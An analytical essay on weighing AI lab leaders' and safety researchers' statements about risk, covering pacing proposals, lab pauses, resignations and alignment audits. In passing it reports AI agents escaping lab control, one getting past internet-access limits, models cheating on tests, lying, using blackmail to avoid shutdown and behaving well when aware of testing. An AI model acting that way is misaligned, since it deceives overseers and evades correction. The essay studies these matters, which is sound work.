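1. frontier labs give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have;
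2. companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments, agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
3. those governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states such as China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training, and he expects a coordinated slowdown to give labs time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. A coordinated slowdown would hurt Anthropic much less than slowing down alone. It would also tend to preserve the companies' existing ranking, in which Anthropic was near the top.

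Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could choose not to release what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He was rejecting the essay's main point, which was about how fast companies improve their models.

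Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Google then released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company can want a shared slowdown and refuse to slow down alone, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy, but it shows how little the endorsement committed him to. The four leaders' agreement counts for much less than four independent warnings, because three of them were responding to the fourth, at a moment when worry about AI was popular, and only Altman promised to do anything.

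Part 2 goes further, proposing a law that would require companies to assess risks before they train frontier models or use them internally. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models, and that regulators could block releases and even training. The law would also limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their own successors, by making companies wait before they use a new model to develop the next one.

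Anthropic has voluntarily adopted parts of this plan. It has delayed its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models, and it is moving more than 100 additional employees to work such as alignment and security. It now requires a 14-day wait before a new model that advances the frontier is used for research on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

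The essay does not ask for a pause or a ban. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and AI can be built safely. Zvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Zvi also wants him to say whether he would support a pause that bound every country. If Amodei's only real objection were that China might not stop, he could say yes. His answer would show how much of his opposition comes from the race and how much from his hopes for the technology.

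The six-week delay is also a much smaller step than Amodei's diagnosis in the September essay calls for. He said that an extra year, at the low end, could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of that. METR found that the pace of development at Anthropic had doubled. At that pace, a company that did nothing for six weeks would still make about 92 weeks of progress in a year, measured at the old speed. Amodei does not present six weeks as sufficient, though, and one company acting alone can't give the world an extra year.

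### The charge of self-interest

Critics who call the warnings self-serving have at least two motives in mind. One is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to burden its rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made this charge against Part 2. He argued that regulating labs that can afford "armies of lawyers" would let those incumbents write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei, who thinks a lot about aligning AI, gives no thought to aligning the officials who could switch it off.

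Le Pogam's argument is stronger for some companies than for others. A law that applied only to frontier labs would spare a small video company and burden Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It would harm a company that was trying to become a frontier lab and could not afford to comply. That would help Anthropic in the long run, but Anthropic already has well-funded competitors that could afford to comply.

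Amodei's record on state laws also fits the theory poorly. An incumbent that expected to write the federal rules would want them to override stricter state laws. In June 2025, Amodei called a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, proposed by Republicans in Congress, "too blunt", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. In Part 2 he again wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

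The evidence is better for a milder version of the charge. In the 2025 article, Amodei wanted a national standard requiring companies to disclose how they test their models, and he noted that Anthropic already did so. Such a rule would add very little to Anthropic's own burden. By contrast, the waiting period in Part 2 would be at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has imposed on itself, and the power to block training would cover Anthropic's own. Both would burden Anthropic heavily, so they would be strange things to ask for if the aim were to hurt rivals.

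Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei sincerely believes what he writes, but argues that the belief "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and he expects Amodei to revise them if they ever hinder the company.

Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who work beside its employees, with the same skills and a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for those jobs, and that if the AI industry's own funders pay them competitive salaries, they are no longer independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Amodei had offered banking as a precedent, but Karpf replies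 that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it.

Events since September partly support Karpf. Zvi reports that labs have let evaluators in but, to protect their intellectual property, have not given them the full access that employees have. Karpf predicted this kind of revision. He also accused Amodei of wanting the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, but Part 2 calls for mandatory testing and says that nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution. The criticism about going public still stands. At the opening of trading, Amodei said that the money "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", which may be true, but any chief executive would say the same on that day.

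The other motive is marketing. On this reading, Amodei warns of danger to make his product sound impressive and his company responsible, and the September essay was a ploy ahead of the share sale. The evidence is mostly timing. The Decoder noted that in June 2026 he published an essay on AI policy in the same weeks that Anthropic filed for its offering and released a new model. Quartz called an earlier essay, from January, a "positioning statement".

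This is weak evidence. Amodei published at least four long essays about AI in 2026, and Anthropic had launches or financial milestones during much of the year, so some essays would have appeared close to one even if he had chosen the dates at random. Alberto, who mentions the marketing theory without adopting it, observes that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it.

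### Alexander's three replies

Alexander (2026) calls all such stories "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He begins with experts who have no company to promote. In a 2024 survey, over half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similar disaster. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and became campaigners in 2023. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, although by his own account Hinton had to quit Google first.

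This is good evidence that AI companies did not invent the danger to sell products. But it adds very little weight to Amodei's own warning, because listeners persuaded by outsiders' agreement can rely on the outsiders directly. Agreeing with him about the danger also doesn't mean agreeing with his remedy. A researcher who fears extinction could easily think that Amodei's plan is too weak, or that it favors Anthropic too much.

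Alexander's next argument is that the leaders were worried before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in the technology industry, he discussed MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky and others in a conversation whose record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he worked mainly on safety, and said he hoped that the growing number of organisations building AI could be made to cooperate. He published recognisably the same plan nine years later. He therefore can't have made up the worry to sell shares.

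But someone can sincerely hold a belief for years and voice it only when it is convenient. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In late 2023 he said that he didn't think we would all go extinct and that we were heading for "the best world ever". By September 2026 he was calling a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody unacceptable. He may have changed his mind twice, or he may have held roughly the same view throughout and talked about different parts of it to different audiences.

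Amodei has varied his emphasis too. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Presumably he still had the dangers in mind. So although the 2013 record shows that he means what he says about risk, it doesn't explain why he chose to say it in September 2026. He says he spoke because AI began to advance much faster over the summer and the Hugging Face incident alarmed him. Both events happened, and both would have given a sincere person a reason to speak then.

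Alexander's remaining argument, that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb", is a strong one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to Part 2 by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Such a ban would destroy much of what Anthropic's investors have paid for. A chief executive who only wanted a higher share price would be taking a strange risk by telling lawmakers that his industry might lose control of its products.

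The warnings look less commercially foolish in hindsight than they would have as a plan. Anthropic's offering sold above its expected price two months after the September essay, and its shares jumped on the day of Part 2. Alexander wrote in October and could not have known either fact. Neither proves that the warnings helped, because Anthropic's revenue was also growing extremely fast, but the warnings did no visible damage.

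Commercial pressure can affect what lab leaders say without any conspiracy. Suppose a leader has ten sincere thoughts about AI, and five of them win him recruits, respectful press coverage and the most attention inside his company. He will probably voice those five more often, without deciding to mislead anyone. Alexander's evidence against a conspiracy is strong, but it is much weaker against this kind of selection. A listener who accepts all of it should conclude that Amodei is sincere, but still won't know whether he is right or what he has left unsaid.

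### Leaders in other businesses

If expressing alarm were profitable for every company that sells AI, more executives would do it. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. In April 2024 he said that nothing the industry would be working on in the next year came close to posing that sort of risk. Jensen Huang ran Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, until he resigned in November 2026. He told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never once worried about the technology, and compared it to a microwave oven. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, also says he isn't worried.

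Each of these men has reasons to reassure people. A slowdown in training would have cut Nvidia's sales to every lab. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, made its money from advertising and had little to gain from rules written with Anthropic in mind. LeCun would find it harder to raise money if the public decided that AI was too dangerous to build. Their statements therefore deserve about as little weight as the first leader's reassurance in the worked example.

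Amazon owns close to 11 per cent of Anthropic, so it would gain if warnings about extinction raised Anthropic's value. Yet its chief executive, Andy Jassy, praised the benefits of AI in his April 2024 letter to shareholders and didn't mention extinction. He apparently saw no advantage in mentioning it, since Amazon earns far more from its other businesses than it could from a small rise in the value of its stake.

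The pattern has two plausible explanations. Warnings may be profitable only for a company that markets itself as responsible. If so, Anthropic's incentives differ from Nvidia's, and the capture and marketing theories become somewhat more plausible. The pattern could also be a selection effect, since people who already feared AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic, while nobody started a chip company or a social network for that reason. Amodei's presence at the 2013 discussion supports the second explanation in his case. Both are probably at work, and the comparison can't separate them, because the people who have worried longest also run the companies with the most to gain from a reputation for caution.

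### What the pauses cost

Actions are harder to fake than essays, and OpenAI and Anthropic took several in 2026. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

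| Act | Month (2026) | What prompted it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models | August | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks, and a longer wait for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and pauses some riskier training | August | Review of safety after its models broke into three organisations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses other training and tool use for its most capable models | September | An agent in training got past limits on its internet access | Open-ended when announced |
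| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Concerns among its own researchers | A planned October release |
| Anthropic delays its next model and pauses general releases | November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

The August pauses and OpenAI's September pause followed incidents in which agents had got out of the companies' control. A company in that position has to stop and find out what happened, if only because its customers and lawyers will insist. Even leaders who thought alignment was on track would probably have paused, so the pauses are weak evidence of what these leaders believed, although the incidents themselves are evidence about alignment.

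GPT-6.1 Astra is a better case. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted it over safety concerns raised by its researchers, and said it needed to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. No outside victim had forced the decision. Even so, another public failure that autumn would have badly hurt OpenAI, so a purely selfish company might also have held the model back. The decision is more useful as evidence about the model, because a company does not normally give up a flagship release over a problem it considers minor.

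Anthropic's November delay is the most voluntary act in the table. Amodei calls it substantial because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and his essay describes "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But outsiders cannot easily verify that the new model would otherwise have been ready to train in November, because a delay caused by engineering problems would look the same to them. OpenAI's share offering shows how easily a company can attach a safety reason to a decision it had other reasons for. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models, which were bringing in revenue at a rate of $81 billion a year by the end of October.

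The rise in the share price creates a further difficulty. If investors reward delays, a leader with no interest in safety has a reason to announce one, and a delay is no longer a costly signal. This matters more for the next company that delays than for Anthropic, because we should judge a leader's sincerity by the cost he expected when he made the decision, and Amodei can't have counted on a 16 per cent rise.

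Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its six-week delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January. An extension would be stronger evidence than the original delay, because each extra week gives Google and OpenAI a chance to take Anthropic's customers. The embedded evaluators could strengthen that evidence by reporting whether the model was otherwise ready to train.

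## What can be learned from safety staff who stay and those who resign?

Alignment researchers see the work more closely than chief executives do and have less need to think about investors, customers and lawmakers when they speak. Their verdicts may therefore be better evidence, but outsiders hear from very few of them. To be heard, a researcher has to join a lab and feel free to talk, and most of those who make the news do so by resigning. The mix of opinions changes at each of these steps, so the public can get a distorted picture of what researchers think even if every speaker is honest.

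### Who joins, and who feels free to talk

People who join a lab's safety team are often worried about AI. Coxon chose Anthropic partly for its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher who still works there, wrote in a thread archived by The Code that current methods can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but nothing can robustly align them. He does the job because he hopes it will make extinction less likely. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has advised the US government, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) quotes him saying that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

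All three apparently thought they could do some good from the inside. Self-selection keeps out both people who think a lab's approach is hopeless and people who think the danger is imaginary. Safety staff therefore tend to think the problem is serious but can be solved with work. When they say that alignment is hard but tractable, they are partly repeating the belief that led them to apply.

Once safety staff have joined a company, they may not be free to say what they think. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, saying he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that it was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the company's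 chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But according to a copy of Vox's report on North County Cruisers, the site had obtained company documents with both men's signatures that complicated these accounts.

So for about five years, the silence of people who had left OpenAI was weak evidence that they were content. Some may have had no complaints, but others may have kept quiet because speaking out could have lost them a large part of their savings.

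Informal pressure is harder to document. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, released interviews about existential risk with current and former lab employees. Zvi writes that such interviews tend to feature former employees because labs discourage current ones from discussing the subject. He thinks the pressure is mainly cultural, though some staff also lack permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. People who agree to discuss extinction with a group that warns about AI are probably also more worried than their colleagues. The interviews are evidence that some insiders are afraid, but they can't show how common the fear is.

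Zvi also concludes that companies trying to market their products through talk of doom would not silence employees who wanted to talk about it. This is a reasonable argument against a planned campaign, but a less convincing one against the milder theory that a company wants its warnings to come from its chief executive, in words he has chosen. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers phrase things to sound sensible in the press and express fear in private, which would fit either view.

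That is hearsay, but people in a position to contradict him supported him. Hubinger and Marks backed him publicly while still working at Anthropic, and so did their colleague Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Their support is good evidence that the fear inside Anthropic is real. It also suggests either that the pressure to keep quiet is weaker than Zvi believes or that Coxon's post made it safer to speak.

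### Leike's case for optimism

Leike's January 2026 post shows how much weight a reassuring verdict from a current employee can deserve, because he gives his evidence and admits its limits.

Leike had been nervous a year earlier. Labs were expanding their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, and some of the first models trained this way behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, though Anthropic fixed most of that before release. Leike wrote an internal memo about his worries, and he now says the memo "didn't age well".

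Leike's main evidence for this comes from automated auditing. Researchers give an AI agent a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that will be shut down unless it harms people. The agent tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and a separate model judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better on these audits than the two models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. The most important lesson Leike draws is that simple fixes work well. Anthropic used some extra training data to cut the rate of behaviour like the blackmail to essentially zero in Sonnet 4.5, and he reports that it has stayed there.

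Anthropic produced this measure of its own success, and Claude now does the auditing. The company also uses the results to decide what to fix, so a rising score may partly show that Anthropic is getting better at passing its own test. Leike calls the measure "very imperfect", though he considers it the best available. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well on it as Opus 4.5, and a company that had designed a test to flatter itself would probably not have reported a tie with its main rival. But even a test that is fair to every company could miss the behaviour that matters most.

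The models might also have behaved well because they knew they were being tested, a possibility Leike takes seriously. While developing Opus 4.5, his colleagues found training data that made the model more likely to notice tests, and removed it. If test awareness had been producing the good scores, removing the data should have worsened them. Instead, the finished model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. This is the strongest reasoning in the post, although other parts of the training could also have improved the model's behaviour. Leike says that he can't vouch for other companies' models on this point.

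His least welcome admission is that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 looking for better ways to supervise models on what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks", made little progress, and does not really know why. These tasks are difficult and have no clear way to grade the answer. Deciding which research idea deserves a year of work is a typical example.

Leike wants to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research about as well as human specialists, and have it work out how to align superintelligence instead of expecting people to do so directly. His plan therefore relies on AI doing what he accepts is a hard fuzzy task, but he thinks there are ways around the difficulty. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas, and a model with poor judgement could try many ideas and discard the failures.

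One problem with this, which a reader raised in a comment under the post, is that copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human science corrects itself because different researchers make different ones. Goldman's point about devoted followers also applies. If a thousand copies of Claude approve a safety method, a listener learns little more than if one copy did.

In an informal poll reported in the post, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools. If a team's output is proportional to its size, their answers imply that the tools raise output per person by roughly 11 to 33 per cent. That is a real benefit, but well short of an automated researcher, which Leike describes as "in sight". None of the managers had to give anyone up, so this figure too rests on statements they risked nothing by making.

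The 2025 memo counts in Leike's favour because it shows that he can become more worried when the evidence gets worse. But he was head of alignment research at Anthropic, and the public learned of his worry only after it had passed. Anyone relying on public statements in the first half of 2025 would have missed it. If his fears had grown instead, he might have published the memo, resigned or said nothing, and outsiders can't tell which.

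His own history shows how long such a silence can last. Until May 2024 he helped lead a team at OpenAI that had given itself four years to work out how to align superintelligence. When he resigned, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, which most of the public had not known until then.

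Leike's 2024 and 2026 statements address different questions, so they don't contradict each other. In 2024 he complained that OpenAI was not giving safety enough priority. In 2026 he wrote about how solvable alignment is and did not assess whether Anthropic gives safety enough priority. His silence on that doesn't show that he is satisfied, because he did not publicly criticise OpenAI's priorities until he left.

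Leike was already writing hopefully about alignment in 2022, when he worked for OpenAI. This is some evidence that his optimism doesn't come from bias towards Anthropic, his present employer, but it also means he would probably have called the problem solvable over a wide range of results. His overall verdict should therefore move a listener only slightly. The audit results deserve more weight, and the failure on fuzzy tasks deserves the most, because it is awkward for both his company and the plan he has promoted.

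### Hubinger's case for worry

Hubinger published his essay a couple of months before Leike's post, and Leike commented on the draft. They agree on most of the facts. Both think current models are fairly well aligned, say the hard part is still to come, and want to automate alignment research.

Hubinger explains why he is still worried using a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah. The scale runs from inventing the steam engine, at the easy end, through the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science, near the hard end. If labs only have to train away bad behaviour that people can detect, alignment is at the easy end and Hubinger expects them to succeed. But he has seen little evidence that rules out the Apollo level.

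In early 2024 he described three ways training could produce a misaligned model and gave a probability that each would be a catastrophic problem. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* revisits them.

| How training might go wrong | His estimate in early 2024 | What he says in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| A model becomes misaligned just from learning to predict huge amounts of text | 5–10% | Increasingly unlikely; now 1–5% |
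| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Long training on tasks such as running a business rewards the pursuit of power and resources | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and largely untested |

Hubinger lowered his estimate where evidence had come in, as a fair-minded pessimist should. But labs had not yet done much of the training he fears most, so good audit results in 2025 gave him little evidence about his largest worry. This may be why he found them less reassuring than Leike did.

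The two men differ mainly over timing. Hubinger calls the automated researcher "a very good plan", but thinks people still have to work on the hard problems themselves. Labs would have to align the automated researcher first, which could mean solving some of those problems without its help, and the researcher might then need more time than a race between companies allows. Leike replies to the first point that people will be able to check a human-level researcher's work, since alignment is their own field. Neither has data to settle whether the hard problems will arrive before or after a trustworthy automated researcher.

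Leike and Hubinger work for the same company, so its interests can't easily explain why they disagree, but their research might. Leike has long hoped to hand alignment research over to AI. Hubinger wants to build more "model organisms", models deliberately made misaligned so that researchers can study the problem. He writes that this work is critical for producing evidence that the hard problems are real, and that such evidence will help persuade the rest of the world to invest. Both may be sincere, but each has reached the conclusion that makes his own work most valuable.

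By September 2026 Hubinger was speaking more directly about pace. Stanciuc reports that he conceded in a reply to Coxon that Anthropic had no plan, and said the company was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to align superintelligence. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he also said that the risk from present models is low and that self-improvement is happening faster than the company had thought.

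Hubinger's admission that a safety plan is missing reflects badly on a company that is about to sell shares. Its likelihood ratio is therefore probably closer to 3, the earlier example's figure for alarm that goes against the speaker's interests, than to 1.2. His remark about present models deserves less weight because Anthropic sells those models.

### What the people who left gave up

A resignation can be a costly signal, but the cost varies a great deal from one person to the next.

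Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, which he said was around 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he seems to have kept his and given up only his job and whatever he would have earned by staying. His refusal still shows how sincere he was, because he expected to lose the shares when he made it.

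Leike probably gave up much less. He moved to Anthropic to do "basically the same job", according to Fortune (2024), when experienced AI researchers were reportedly getting pay packages of up to $10 million. The amount of OpenAI stock he left behind, if any, does not seem to be public.

Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic until February 2026. He resigned with a two-page letter and said he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry, according to Tech Brew (2026). How much he gave up by leaving is not public either.

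The best-documented case is that of Coxon, who left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he says in Axios' *Scoop*. But he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which he was accusing of the same recklessness. Those shares could also lose value if his warning led to an industry-wide slowdown, so they gave him a financial reason to keep quiet.

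| Person | Left | What he risked or gave up | What he kept | Where he went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Expected to lose about $1.7 million in vested shares | Apparently the shares | A forecasting nonprofit |
| Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Not public | His line of work | Anthropic |
| Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Not public | Not public | Planned to study poetry |
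| Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Shares due to vest two months later | OpenAI shares | Said he was leaving the industry |

What each person was in a position to know still matters. Coxon researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. That gave him a good view of how fast capabilities were growing but a less direct view of whether alignment methods work. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. His complaint was a prediction that companies under pressure to race will cut corners. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* retells a Wall Street Journal interview in which he called Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but said that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

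An outsider with an interest in economics could have made Coxon's argument about racing. His position inside the labs lends more weight to his account of what colleagues say in private, which is also the part that Benton and the others could confirm.

Sharma's letter contains hardly any verdict on alignment. He wrote that "the world is in peril", but he meant several connected crises, not only AI. According to CNN (2026), he referred to Anthropic only vaguely and did not give his reasons for leaving. Anthropic told CNN that he had not been its head of safety, which is a fair correction but also suits the company. His reasons may have been strong, but readers can't update on them without knowing what they were.

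### Optimists leave too

Garriga-Alonso left safety work for the opposite reason: he expected current methods to be enough. People who come to agree with him have much less reason to spend their careers on the problem.

If optimists leave alignment work faster than pessimists, the field will grow more pessimistic without any new evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 optimists and 50 pessimists work on alignment. Each year 20 per cent of the optimists leave because they think the job is nearly done, and 10 per cent of the pessimists leave because they have lost hope. After five years about 16 optimists and 30 pessimists remain. A survey would then find that nearly two thirds of alignment researchers were pessimistic, up from half, although nobody had changed their mind.

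The size of this effect is unclear, since one resignation can't establish a trend. But people who leave because they feel reassured are easy to overlook, because they usually move on to another subject, while those who leave because they are afraid often keep talking about AI for years. A survey that included people who left the field several years ago would give a better picture than one that covered only those who stayed.

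### Are the letters written for the next employer?

The journalist Jacob Silverman has criticized public resignation letters as cover letters that advertise the writer's conscience to potential employers. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* similarly complains about "self-exonerating advertisements".

The charge fits Leike best. He criticised OpenAI for neglecting safety and was soon working for a rival that recruits people who care about it. But he was already one of the best-known alignment researchers, so he hardly needed a letter to find work. The charge fits the others badly. Someone who leaves to study poetry doesn't need to denounce the AI industry, and Coxon says he has left that industry altogether. Kokotajlo could have signed a document to protect his shares and still looked for a job. Robert O'Callahan, who worked on faster and cheaper AI chips at Google, resigned in a few plain sentences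 saying that AI was already progressing too fast.

That reply is incomplete, because a person can gain from a letter without looking for a job at a lab. Fame helps anyone who later wants to write a book, raise money for a nonprofit or advise politicians. Kokotajlo now has a public reputation that depends on people taking AI risk seriously. It would be unfair to assume he planned this, but the longer someone works as a critic of AI companies, the more they stand to lose by changing their mind.

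Some people who leave with serious complaints never publish a letter. According to Futurism, Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, left quietly after telling colleagues in an internal message that the company had turned his team into a propaganda arm and discouraged research on AI's harms. His accusation was more specific than anything in Sharma's letter. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argued in 2024 that a public letter from OpenAI whistleblowers was too general and didn't tie its warnings to particular events. Outsiders often get the least checkable version of what a departing employee believes, and confidentiality agreements may explain some of this.

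### How many resignations should worry us?

A listener can learn almost nothing from a single resignation letter about whether alignment is on track, even if the writer is honest and well informed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the frontier labs employ 200 safety staff, who each decide independently whether to resign. In an average year, 4 of them resign in public alarm if alignment is on track, because any large group contains some people who are gloomier than the evidence warrants. If alignment is behind, the average is 12. The actual number varies by chance around these averages.

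The chance that at least one alarmed resignation letter appears in a given year is 98 per cent if alignment is on track and almost 100 per cent if it is behind. The likelihood ratio from learning only that somebody has resigned in alarm is therefore about 1.02, so a listener who was 70 per cent sure that alignment was behind should remain about 70 per cent sure.

A complete count is much more informative. If the year's total is *k* letters, then

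likelihood ratio = (12 ÷ 4)^*k* × e^−(12 − 4) = 3^*k* × e^−8

For 9 letters the likelihood ratio is about 6.6, which should raise the listener's belief that alignment is behind from 70 to 94 per cent. For 7 letters it is only 0.73, so a listener who knew the usual numbers should be slightly reassured, even though seven alarmed resignations would produce seven alarming headlines.

This calculation assumes that people decide independently, and they often don't. A respected colleague's resignation may prompt others to leave, or a single incident may alarm them all. If letters always arrived in groups of three, nine letters would be only three separate events. The average would then be 1.3 events in a good year and 4 in a bad one, and the ratio would fall from 6.6 to about 1.9.

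| What the listener learns | Likelihood ratio | Belief in "behind" (was 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one letter appeared | 1.02 | about 70% |
| 7 independent letters | 0.73 | about 63% |
| 9 independent letters | 6.6 | about 94% |
| 9 letters in three groups of three | 1.9 | about 81% |

The result also depends heavily on averages that nobody knows. If the true averages were 6 and 10 instead of 4 and 12, nine independent letters would give a ratio of only 1.8.

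Secret contracts can distort the calculation even more. Suppose that non-disparagement agreements silence half of those who would have spoken, so that the average number of letters falls from 4 to 2 if alignment is on track and from 12 to 6 if it isn't. If 3 letters appear, someone who knows about the agreements should treat this as evidence of about 2 to 1 that alignment is on track, while someone who doesn't know will treat it as evidence of about 110 to 1. The harm from OpenAI's terms therefore went beyond the loss of a few letters, because the terms could make outsiders far too confident that alignment was on track.

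Real departures are hard to count as verdicts on the pace of alignment research. Tech Brew found at least four prominent people "loud quitting" OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, but hardly any of that week's departures came with such a verdict. Sharma's letter was vague, and Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI, objected to its plans for advertising. CNN reported that two co-founders of xAI had left for unclear reasons, along with at least five other staff, while Musk said that he had reorganised the company. CNN also reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive it accused of discriminating against a colleague, which she denied.

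The best-known attrition figure comes from Kokotajlo, who estimated in August 2024 that OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within the year. He was a critic who had already left, and the company had not published its own figures. If he was roughly right, nearly half the group had gone, and only a few of them had explained why in public. Their judgements were not independent, because many of them had lived through the same dispute about the company's priorities, after which OpenAI broke up Leike's team in May. Some went on to do similar work elsewhere, as Leike did. The figure is fairly good evidence that OpenAI was neglecting this work in 2024, but we can learn little from it about whether anyone could solve alignment.

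There is not even a rough figure for 2026. Ghaffary reports only that "several" safety staff had resigned from major labs in the months before September. Many of them were probably reacting to the same incidents. Labs could make this evidence much more useful by publishing how many safety staff they employ and how many leave each year, and by confirming that those who leave are free to speak.

A petition avoids some of these problems, since people can sign it and keep their jobs. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Signing is less risky than resigning, and the risk falls further once a thousand colleagues have signed, so the signatures aren't independent either. But the number of signatures does show that some employees who stay also worry about pace.

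### Why one letter spread

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Leike's resignation post in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Sharma's letter reached about a million in its first 48 hours. These figures cover different lengths of time, but the gap is very large and bears no relation to expertise. Leike had helped run alignment research at OpenAI, while Coxon was a 27-year-old who did not work on safety and, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, had never posted on the site before.

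Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing. When Leike resigned, there was little organised opposition to AI data centres. By September 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought building them rapidly was a bad idea, and 77 per cent worried about their electricity bills. People already angry with AI companies were ready to share an insider's accusation. The researcher Nathan Lambert gives a similar explanation on his blog, Interconnects, calling the later resignation a "fairly innocuous event" that happened to occur in a very different environment.

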